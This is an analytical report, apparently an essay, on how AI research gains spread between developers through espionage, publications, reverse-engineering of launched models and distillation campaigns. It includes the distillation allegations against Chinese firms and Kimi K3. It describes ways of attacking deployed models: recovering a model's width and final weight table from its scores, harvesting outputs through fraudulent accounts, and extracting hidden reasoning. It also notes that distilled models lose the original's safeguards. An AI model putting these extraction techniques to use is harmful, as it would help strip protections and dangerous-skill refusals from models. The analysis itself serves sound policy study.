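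Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the spies saved any time. Soviet scientists could not be sure that the documents were genuine, so they laboriously checked and adapted everything. But Gordin accepts that the stolen material spared them much uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* sides mostly with Holloway, because checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That seems right, and it applies even more strongly to AI. A follower can test many stolen training methods on a small model within days, although methods that only work at scale take much more compute to check.

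If theft saved an AI developer a similar third of the time, a follower that needed six months to catch up would do it in four. That would not give it the lead, and it would have to keep stealing to maintain the advantage. Theft can help much more than average when it gets a follower around a shortage. The Soviet Union was short of good uranium ore because the Western allies had tried to buy up the world's supply, but its spies gave it a tested design for a plutonium bomb, which it could make with the ore it had. A method that saves compute could likewise help a Chinese developer work around a shortage of chips, and would be worth much more to that developer than to one with chips to spare.

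The Soviet Union could use the nuclear secrets it stole only because it already had strong physicists, chemists and engineers. Holloway thought espionage would have helped even more if Soviet leaders had paid closer attention to it during the war. Spies also could not pass on research taste, the sense of which problems and methods are worth pursuing. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* suggests that a spy agency might try to move people from the leader to the follower instead, but notes that Moscow never fully trusted the spies it brought home. An AI company can try to hire the rival's researchers who have that taste.

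## What do publications and product launches give away?

AI companies publish some of their research gains in papers, technical reports and open-weight models. The leading US companies now disclose much less about training than they did in 2020. But selling a model still shows competitors what it can do, and they can make good use of that even without a paper.

### Who still publishes

OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the number of weights and the proportions of the training text that came from web pages, books and Wikipedia. OpenAI left both out of its 2023 report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, dataset size or training time for several of their largest systems. OpenAI released two open-weight language models in August 2025, its first since GPT-2,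 but kept its best models closed.

Google published the transformer in 2017, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one of the newspaper's sources at DeepMind: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. Recently, the first rival to match each leading model has done so within about three and a half months, so a paper held back for six months may come out after a rival has caught up with the model that used the method.

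Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models private, and much of what it publishes concerns safety, as is common among the leading companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety papers of five companies and six universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The companies' work increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment (making models behave as intended). Safety papers can still help a rival build better models. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI from human feedback, partly as safety work, and it later became a standard step in making chatbots.

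Meta has changed course twice on releasing open models. It was known for its open-weight Llama models, though it published no technical report for Llama 4 (Stanford University, 2025). In April 2026 it launched Muse Spark as a closed model, which Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) described as a pivot from its earlier strategy. By August Meta was releasing a small open model, Muse Glimmer, and Zuckerberg was warning against leaving control of advanced AI to a select few, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026). Meta released an open version of Muse Spark in October, six months after the closed one. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), it claimed only to have the best open-weight model from the United States, so the leading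 companies probably had little to learn from it.

Chinese developers are more open with their weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3's, and Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models with ERNIE 4.5, citing DeepSeek's example, according to Epoch AI. Alibaba, however, has moved towards closed releases. Open weights don't guarantee openness about anything else. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators, gave DeepSeek 32 points and Alibaba 26.

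The average score on that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14. The drop in the average overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and added four companies that all scored badly. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 50. Many indicators also cover information that competitors have no use for, such as how a company measures its products' effects on society. Basic facts about a model's size and design are more useful to them, and Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero on those.

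Most AI start-ups have published little. A July 2026 preprint by the Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and colleagues studied 317 private AI companies worth more than $1 billion. Over half had never led a scientific paper, according to an article by Celina Zhao reprinted in *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers. The preprint didn't count blog posts and technical reports, where companies now announce much of their work.

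### Why publish at all?

Publishing a method earns a company little directly. A drug company can patent a discovery and charge others for using it. Google patented parts of the transformer too, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist whom Zhao interviewed, doubts that anyone pays to use them. Companies that publish mostly do so for indirect benefits.

Publishing helps a company recruit, since researchers build their reputations on papers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers' careers. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it less attractive. But current and former staff also mentioned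 rivals' cash offers, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Of those who left DeepMind in the past year, 39% went to one of those two companies, which also disclose little about training, so the publication rules were probably a minor reason for most of them. Even so, if an embargo drives a researcher to a rival, the rival gets the unpublished method along with someone who knows how to use it.

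Companies also publish so that outsiders can check their claims. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had helped its researchers find new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind (*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the HAWK attack is very easy to verify, because anyone can run the code against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovers the keys. The AES attack is harder to check, because even with a machine-checked proof, experts have to confirm that it proves the right statement. A company that wants credit for such a result therefore has to disclose much of it.

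Open weights bring a company free work from outsiders, as Zuckerberg argued for Llama in 2024. For example, outside engineers got DeepSeek's model to run well on AMD chips, and DeepSeek can use what they learned. If enough developers build tools around one company's design, that design becomes a standard, and the company benefits from tools that others paid for. Followers have more to gain from this than leaders do, because they have fewer secrets to lose and need more help. That may be one reason Chinese developers release so many of their weights.

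### What a rival learns from a launch

After one company makes an AI breakthrough, others may realise that they can do it too and put much more effort into trying. Epoch AI calls this the "four minute mile" effect. Roger Bannister became the first person to run a mile in under four minutes in May 1954, and John Landy did it 46 days later. Landy's run is weak evidence for the effect, though, because he had been running the mile in about four minutes and two seconds for over a year and might have broken the barrier that summer anyway.

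A rival's publication or launch can save a company a lot of time when research involves many dead ends. Suppose a company has five ideas for improving its models, only one of them works, and each takes a month to test. If the company tests them in random order, it will need three months on average. If a rival's launch reveals which idea works, the company needs only one month. Usually a launch reveals less, perhaps only that one of the five must work. The search then takes as long as before, but the company won't give up after the third failure.

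### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI launched o1-preview in September 2024, it announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason at length. It also published charts showing that scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think. On a 2024 mathematics contest for strong high-school students, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while the full o1, which OpenAI had not yet released, solved 74%. Competitors could see that the approach worked and was worth a lot of compute.

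OpenAI withheld the model's size, the practice problems, how it scored answers and the amount of compute behind the charts. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Even so, at least four other developers had shown their own reasoning models within 130 days.

| Model | Developer | Date | Days after o1-preview | What the developer made available |
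|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 | Trial access |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | 28 November 2024 | 77 | Weights |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 | Trial access |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 | Weights and a paper |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 | A paper |

DeepSeek had probably started before OpenAI's announcement, since sixty-nine days is a short time to work out a method and train a model. In February 2024 it had published GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning it later used for R1. Reuters had also reported on OpenAI's project before the launch, in November 2023 under the name Q* and in July 2024 under the name Strawberry.

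DeepSeek's paper on R1 explained the method in far more detail than OpenAI had. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, the engineers took DeepSeek-V3 after pretraining and gave it problems with answers that a program could check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and the program gave each one a reward r for being correct and in the right format. GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

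advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes 16 answers. Four are correct and earn a reward of 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning, yet the model's score on the same mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples at the start, partly to make the reasoning readable, and the score reached 79.8%.

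The paper also described DeepSeek's failed attempts to reward each step of the reasoning separately and to search through many possible continuations, as a chess program does. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 relied on one or both of these methods. OpenAI's launch had given them a direction, but until DeepSeek's paper they had to find out for themselves which methods would fail. Within days of the paper, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the effect in a small model that learned a number puzzle, for about $30 of compute. Training a full-sized R1 is far harder, and DeepSeek had published neither the data nor the training code for it.

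It is unclear how much DeepSeek owed to OpenAI. Mark Chen, an OpenAI research leader, said soon after R1 came out that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. OpenAI has also accused DeepSeek of training on its models' outputs, and both statements could be true. OpenAI has not published o1's training method, so outsiders can't check how similar it is to R1's. Given the date of R1-Lite-Preview, the launch of o1-preview probably saved DeepSeek months at most. The launch may have mattered more to companies that had not yet taken the idea seriously.

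### Rebuilding AlphaFold 2

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, is in some ways a better test, because rivals had no product to use and few outputs to train on. It won the field's main contest by a wide margin in November 2020. DeepMind outlined how the system worked at the contest's conference, but published no paper or code until July 2021.

Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months, with limited public information. The team, led by Minkyung Baek and David Baker at the University of Washington, tested network designs that used the ideas DeepMind had outlined. Their system, RoseTTAFold, approached AlphaFold 2's accuracy but did not equal it.

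Baker's group had come second in the contest, so it already had the expertise and software to make use of a short talk. A newcomer would have got much less from it. Fully matching AlphaFold 2 took longer, even with much better information. In July 2021, DeepMind released a detailed paper and the code for running the model, but not the code for training it. OpenFold, which outside researchers trained from scratch to similar accuracy, came out in June 2022.

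### Working backwards from a product

Competitors can also try to reverse-engineer a model by studying how it behaves. Its speed is one of the better clues to its size. To write each token, a chip normally has to read every weight the model uses for that token, so memory speed limits how fast the model can write.

Muse Spark Open can illustrate the calculation because Meta has published its weight counts. The model has 816 billion weights and uses 42 billion of them for each token. At one byte each, those 42 billion take up 42 gigabytes. Meta ran the model on Apple computers that can read 1.2 terabytes of memory a second, which is enough to read the active weights for about 29 tokens a second. Holding the whole model takes two of the computers, but the limit is the same if each handles half of the layers in turn. Someone who knew only the hardware and saw the model write 29 tokens a second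 could therefore work back to 42 billion active weights.

The other 774 billion weights would stay hidden, because they sit in memory without slowing the model down. The estimate is also wrong if the developer stores each weight in half a byte, splits the reading of the weights among many chips or uses a small model to draft the text. Outsiders seldom know any of this about a closed model. So Epoch AI says only that OpenAI's "mini" models, judging by their speed, plausibly have several times fewer weights than the full versions.

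Price is a weaker clue than speed, since it includes a profit margin that may be large or even negative. Larger models tend to reproduce more obscure facts, so a model that does well on reasoning problems but poorly on factual questions is probably small. OpenAI's mini models, for example, often have weak factual recall. The most recent events that a model can describe also suggest when its developer stopped collecting training text.

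A more exact method appeared in March 2024, in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues. Before choosing a token, a language model holds its internal state as a list of h numbers, where h is the model's width. It multiplies this list, x, by a fixed table of weights, W, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

scores = W × x

The scores all come from h numbers, so they can vary in only h independent ways, even if there are 100,000 of them. Carlini and colleagues collected more than h sets of scores from a model and counted the independent directions among them. For less than $20, they found that two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, had widths of 1,024 and 2,048 respectively. They also recovered both models' table W, apart from an ambiguity that doesn't affect the scores.

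W is only the model's last layer, and it contains no information about the training method and very little about the data. The attack also depended on a feature that let customers get detailed scores. OpenAI and Google changed their services after the researchers warned them, so a company can close this kind of leak without withdrawing the product. But it can't hide that a capability is possible, because anyone who uses the model can see what it does.

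### When two companies find the same thing

Three days after Carlini and colleagues posted their paper, a team at the University of Southern California posted one describing a very similar attack. Coincidences like this are common in science, and they limit what a company can gain by keeping a discovery secret.

In a joint statement published on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. If neither company learned anything from the other, perfect secrecy at one would not have stopped the other from making its own discovery.

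The two companies' discoveries may not match as closely as they seem to. The companies found the weaknesses "in recent months", which could mean days or half a year apart, and they did not say whether they found the same ones. The searches may not have been wholly independent either. Anthropic had published its attacks on HAWK and AES in July, so OpenAI had public evidence that models could do this kind of work. Researchers also move between the two companies, and one who never revealed a result could still have influenced where a new employer looked.

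One coincidence also does not show how often such things happen, because the public would not have heard about a weakness that only one company had found and kept secret. Older secrets in cryptography lasted for very different lengths of time. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption method that three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published in 1977 as RSA. GCHQ's secrecy did not delay them. IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, by 1974, but outsiders did not publish it until about 1990.

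How long a secret lasts depends partly on how many others are looking for it. Suppose a leader keeps secret a training method that each of four rivals would take a year, on average, to find. If their searches are independent and each has the same chance of success every month, the first rival will find the method after three months on average, though any particular rival will still need an average of a year. The leader soon loses its monopoly on the method but stays ahead of most of its rivals for much longer.

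If all four rivals use similar models and test similar ideas, they will tend to find the method at about the same time or miss it together. The leader may then keep its monopoly for longer than three months, but several rivals could catch up at once when it ends. A method that works only at scale should also stay secret for longer than a flaw in a cipher, because a researcher can confirm the flaw with a proof or a short program.

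## How much can rivals learn by training on a model's outputs?

A follower that doesn't know how a leader trained its model can still query that model and train on the answers. This probably lets the follower reach a given level of ability with several times less compute, though the evidence for any figure is thin. In September 2026 three US security agencies made a much stronger claim, that the practice is the core of how six Chinese companies develop AI. Some researchers who train models think its effect is modest and shrinking.

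### Matching probabilities or copying text

The term "distillation" comes from Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who showed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) how to compress a large model, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. The student learns from all the probabilities the teacher assigns, not just from its top answer. Suppose a text begins "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. From the probabilities of the wrong answers, the student also learns that Sydney is a much more natural mistake than Melbourne.

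A model computes such probabilities from raw scores z, one for each possible answer. Hinton and his colleagues first divided the scores by a number T, the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

At a temperature of 1 these are the ordinary probabilities. At 2 the example becomes 69%, 21% and 10%, so the less likely answers count for more. The student then minimises

loss = −w T² Σ_i p_i ln q_i − (1 − w) ln q_c

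Here p and q are the teacher's and student's probabilities at the same temperature, and q_c is the probability the student assigns to the correct answer at a temperature of 1. The sum is smallest when the student matches the teacher exactly, and the last term rewards the student for being right. The weight w sets the balance between these two goals, and Hinton and his colleagues got their best results with most of the weight on matching the teacher. Multiplying by T² makes up for the weaker training signal at high temperatures.

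In one of their experiments, a student model learned to recognise handwritten digits from training data that contained no 3s. After the researchers corrected how readily it guessed 3, it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities the teacher model assigned to 3 when classifying other digits.

Companies that sell access to a model don't reveal all these probabilities, so rivals can't apply this method to it, as Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* What people now call distillation is simpler. The rival collects text that the teacher has written and trains its own model to predict each word from the ones before it:

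loss = −Σ_t ln q(word t | question and earlier words)

This is ordinary training on text, except that a model wrote the text. With enough data, it has much the same effect as the original method. If the teacher completed the sentence about Australia thousands of times, about 8% of the completions would name Sydney, and the student would learn roughly the teacher's probabilities. From a single completion, it would learn only "Canberra", so a rival needs far more of the teacher's output to learn the same amount.

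### Where the answers enter training

Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that developers mostly use distillation after pretraining. They use it mainly in supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on worked examples of, for instance, long chains of reasoning or tool use. A typical dataset has had about a million prompts, each with a good answer, and Lambert thinks finding the prompts is now often the hardest part.

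Reinforcement learning comes next, and a developer has to do that with its own model. With the method DeepSeek used for R1, a model learns nothing from a problem if all 16 of its answers are wrong, because they all earn the same reward. If worked examples from a stronger model improve it just enough to get one of the 16 right, that answer has an advantage of about +3.9, so training makes it more likely. The stronger model's answers can't replace the model's own attempts, because training depends on finding out which of those attempts succeed. Generating them uses most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and distillation doesn't remove the need to do it.

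Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues that developers could even do without the head start. A developer can have its model try each problem many times, keep the correct answers and train on those. That takes more compute but no teacher. Millidge's main evidence is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained to reason without worked examples. He thinks that unreliable scoring and a lack of varied practice problems more often hold back reinforcement learning, and that each developer has to fix these itself.

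A leader's model can help with those problems too. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Alibaba used Claude to help build training environments and study new model designs. Zhipu used it to write practice tasks, judge answers and filter training data, and SenseTime used it to launch and monitor training runs. If Anthropic is right, these companies were getting research help from Claude as well as training on its outputs. Estimates of distillation's value leave out the benefit of that research help, which could be large.

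### What Anthropic and the US government allege

In February 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks on their models, according to Lawfare, a website on national security law. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. In September Anthropic accused seven Chinese companies of such attacks, including those three, and gave new counts for five of the seven.

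| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
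| MiniMax | 13 million | – | – |

Anthropic is the only source for these counts. They cover different periods, and some of the increase may come from better detection.

Most of the companies wanted Claude's skill at coding, using tools and reasoning through long tasks. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers and write replies to politically sensitive questions that would pass Chinese censorship. Alibaba collected the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and, by Anthropic's account, used it in three successive versions of its Qwen models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

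Anthropic also accused Moonshot of passing customers' questions to Claude and showing them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. It counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days and said that Moonshot had saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected customers. 林 (2026) points out in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that people who judged Kimi by those answers were partly judging Claude. The same problem could affect tests run through Moonshot's online service, but not tests run on the published weights.

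In an April memo, the White House warned that distillation let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

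The agencies inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work, but scale can't establish that. Three billion tokens would be only about a ten-thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V4. A small amount of fine-tuning data can matter a lot, but nobody can tell how much from its size. The agencies would need to show how much worse the Chinese models would be without distillation, and they published no such comparison.

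The agencies' advisory also gets some dates wrong. It lists 12 American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but three of them came out after that period. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek released the original R1 in January 2025, before even Claude 3.7 came out. It updated both R1 and V3 later that year, so the agencies may have merged several campaigns or put the end date too early. DeepSeek could still have distilled American models on a large scale, but the advisory is not reliable evidence of which models' outputs it used to train R1 or V3.

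### The replies

Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September accusations when Bloomberg asked, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours, according to 林. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims groundless and described distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry said American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models, accused the United States of wanting to keep a monopoly on computing power and data, and threatened countermeasures. A foreign ministry spokesperson, Mao Ning, attributed China's progress to self-reliance, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

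The ministry had made both arguments in July, in its first reply to the accusations about Kimi K3. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that archived the reply as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that everybody does it. The second argument is better. Anthropic's head of threat research, Jacob Klein, told Bloomberg that the company uses distillation to improve its own models, and developers may freely train on models whose licences allow it, as DeepSeek's licence for R1 does. The dispute is over permission, because Anthropic forbids such use of Claude and doesn't sell access in China. In response to the July accusations, several AI experts said that a model's output has no copyright, so training on it isn't theft of intellectual property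 (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*). Whether they are right makes no difference to the spread of research gains.

### How much difference does it make?

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT by training on its output picked up its confident style but not its knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. Human raters judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and other skills, the copies closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from improving their base models than from imitation.

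Distillation worked much better once models wrote out their reasoning. When DeepSeek released R1, it also used R1's answers to train several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series. Epoch AI compares these models' scores on AIME, a high-school mathematics contest; MATH, which has easier problems; and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions.

| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
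|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, same | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B, same | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B, same | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student came close to R1 on all three tests with about a twentieth as many weights. The smallest kept 86% of R1's score on the easy mathematics test but only 36% on the AIME contest. Distillation worked far better than reinforcement learning alone for a model the size of the largest student. According to DeepSeek's paper, the same 32-billion-weight Qwen model scored 72.6% on AIME after distillation but only 47% after reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's students had an advantage over a rival's, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use all of its written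 reasoning.

Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 takes only about four billion tokens. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, that output would cost $100,000, a trivial sum for an AI company. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. In February, Lambert estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot together had collected 150 to 400 billion, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For comparison, Olmo 3's entire fine-tuning set had 20 billion. Lambert thought the amount the two companies had collected could meaningfully improve a model, but added that researchers often find that a teacher model's answers make the student worse for no obvious reason.

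The amount of compute that distillation saves seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, the Qwen students needed at least a hundred times less pretraining compute than other models with similar scores on MATH, but only several times less on GPQA. Because these results differed so much, Epoch AI also looked for broader evidence. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Its developers had made other improvements as well, so distillation reduced the tokens needed by at most a factor of six. In head-to-head comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to the apparently much smaller GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

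Epoch AI considers this evidence weak but uses it to guess at a severalfold saving, and it expects larger savings for a narrow skill. A severalfold saving could account for the unexplained factor of five between DeepSeek-R1 and o1. The students in these examples are also much smaller than their teachers. Kimi K3 is enormous, and nobody has published a measurement of how much distillation adds to a model that large.

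### Is the effect shrinking?

Lambert thinks that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, when fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement over the pretrained model. Fine-tuning is now just the start of a long process. A developer may start with a frontier model's answers, then use its own model to generate and filter more examples before a large amount of reinforcement learning. The strongest model is often not the best teacher. Groups that publish all their training data have struggled to get better results by switching to stronger teachers, and a smaller model sometimes works best.

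He thinks distillation helps most in fields that are new to a developer, such as hard physics problems, where American companies are far ahead. Hacking is a test of this idea. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to distil the hacking skills of leading American models before releasing GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 was no closer to the frontier in hacking than its predecessor had been, but the American models were improving quickly, so it might have been further behind without the distillation.

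Part of Lambert's case relies on outdated numbers. In February he reasonably called DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to matter, but Anthropic's September count for DeepSeek is 80 times as high. His argument about reinforcement learning doesn't depend on the count, and Millidge independently makes much the same argument. Both men work for organisations that train on other models' output, so they have some interest in playing down the practice. Anthropic sells Claude and has lobbied for export controls on chips, so it has an interest in exaggerating the practice's importance. It says its research shows that distillation can bring significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies collected, but it hasn't published the figures.

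How much distillation matters depends partly on what followers could use instead. Millidge points out that American companies pay firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor billions of dollars to have human experts solve problems and write down their reasoning. Chinese companies get similar material more cheaply from American models. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited most of the leading Chinese labs in 2026, reports that China has no comparable data industry, and that one team there tried local suppliers and found the quality poor. But such an industry would be much easier to build than one for advanced chips, so the newsletter's author expects that losing access to American models would set some companies back only temporarily.

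The same newsletter predicted that independent companies such as Moonshot would rely on distillation much more than labs inside big technology companies, which have their own data. It noted that Anthropic had not caught any of those larger companies. Anthropic has since attributed the largest distillation campaign it has measured to Alibaba, and another to Xiaomi. If those attributions are right, even companies with plenty of their own data still want Claude's answers.

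### Did Claude Fable 5 help train Kimi K3?

In July, days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful public model (Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). The three agencies repeated the accusation in September, writing that Moonshot had extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train Kimi K3.

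Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 launched on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Lambert agrees that, given the timing, Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher. He adds that Fable would be too expensive to use throughout reinforcement learning.

Xian's dates are incomplete. Epoch AI's dates put Fable 5's release 47 days after that of an OpenAI model from April, so it came out by mid-June at the latest. Anyone with access would have had at least a month to use it. Nobody could pretrain a model of Kimi K3's size in a month, but a developer can add worked examples near the end of training, and MiniMax had switched to a new Claude model within a day. Still, the developer would have needed the examples before the last rounds of reinforcement learning, which leaves little time.

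Anthropic's report makes the accusation that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable look weaker. It came out two days after the agencies' advisory and describes in detail how Moonshot collected answers from Claude, mostly from Opus models. The only attempt it describes to collect answers from Fable was by Zhipu, which gave up. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on Fable, Anthropic's best public model, Anthropic would have had good reason to say so. The agencies may have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot may have bought Fable's answers from someone else, but there is no public evidence of either. If Moonshot did train Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, they more likely came from Opus, from which Moonshot allegedly collected much of its data between May and July.

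Test scores can't show whether a rival learned from a model's outputs. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American think tank that wants stronger protection against distillation, puts Fable 5 at 163 on the Epoch index and Kimi K3 at 158. It accepts that such close scores don't establish a cause, because benchmarks can't separate distillation from good engineering. Some Chinese models introduce themselves as Claude, which isn't proof either. Lambert takes it as a sign of training on Claude's reasoning, but Millidge notes that the public web is now full of text from models like Claude, so a developer might pick some up by accident.

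### Abilities without methods

Distillation passes on a model's capabilities but reveals very little about how its developer made it. As with stolen weights, the rival's next training run costs as much as before. The rival also has to collect answers again when the developer releases another model.

The abilities that do transfer can be surprisingly broad. Anthropic reports that a model distilled from a frontier model can gain dangerous skills in biology or hacking even when the collected exchanges contain little about either, much as Hinton's student model recognised threes despite never having seen one. This is probably because general reasoning helps with almost every task. Factual knowledge transfers less well, as the copies of ChatGPT showed, because a model has to learn each fact separately. Claude's safeguards don't transfer, so a distilled model may have the dangerous skills without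 the refusals.

A student model can become more capable than its teacher, although Interconnected repeats the common view that it can't. Lambert's counterexample is Claude Sonnet, which was for a time better than Anthropic's larger Claude Opus. He attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. Reinforcement learning can take a student further still, because it rewards correct answers whether or not the teacher would have given them. A follower can therefore use what it learned from a rival's model as the starting point for its own research gains.

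A model's written chain of reasoning comes closer to revealing its developer's method than its other outputs do, because it shows how the model breaks a problem into steps, checks its work and recovers from errors. A developer that had never trained a reasoning model would learn what good reasoning looks like, but not which practice problems or rewards produced it. That is why the campaigns targeted Claude's reasoning and why the companies try to hide their models' reasoning.

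### Countermeasures and their costs

OpenAI has hidden the full reasoning of its models since o1, Google stopped showing Gemini's, and Anthropic now shows summaries of Claude's. A summary is less useful for training because it leaves out most of the steps, but customers also lose a way to check how the model reached its answer. Outside researchers lose data too. Lambert recalls that prominent early work on reasoning used Gemini's visible traces. Anthropic admits that some companies still managed to extract the hidden reasoning.

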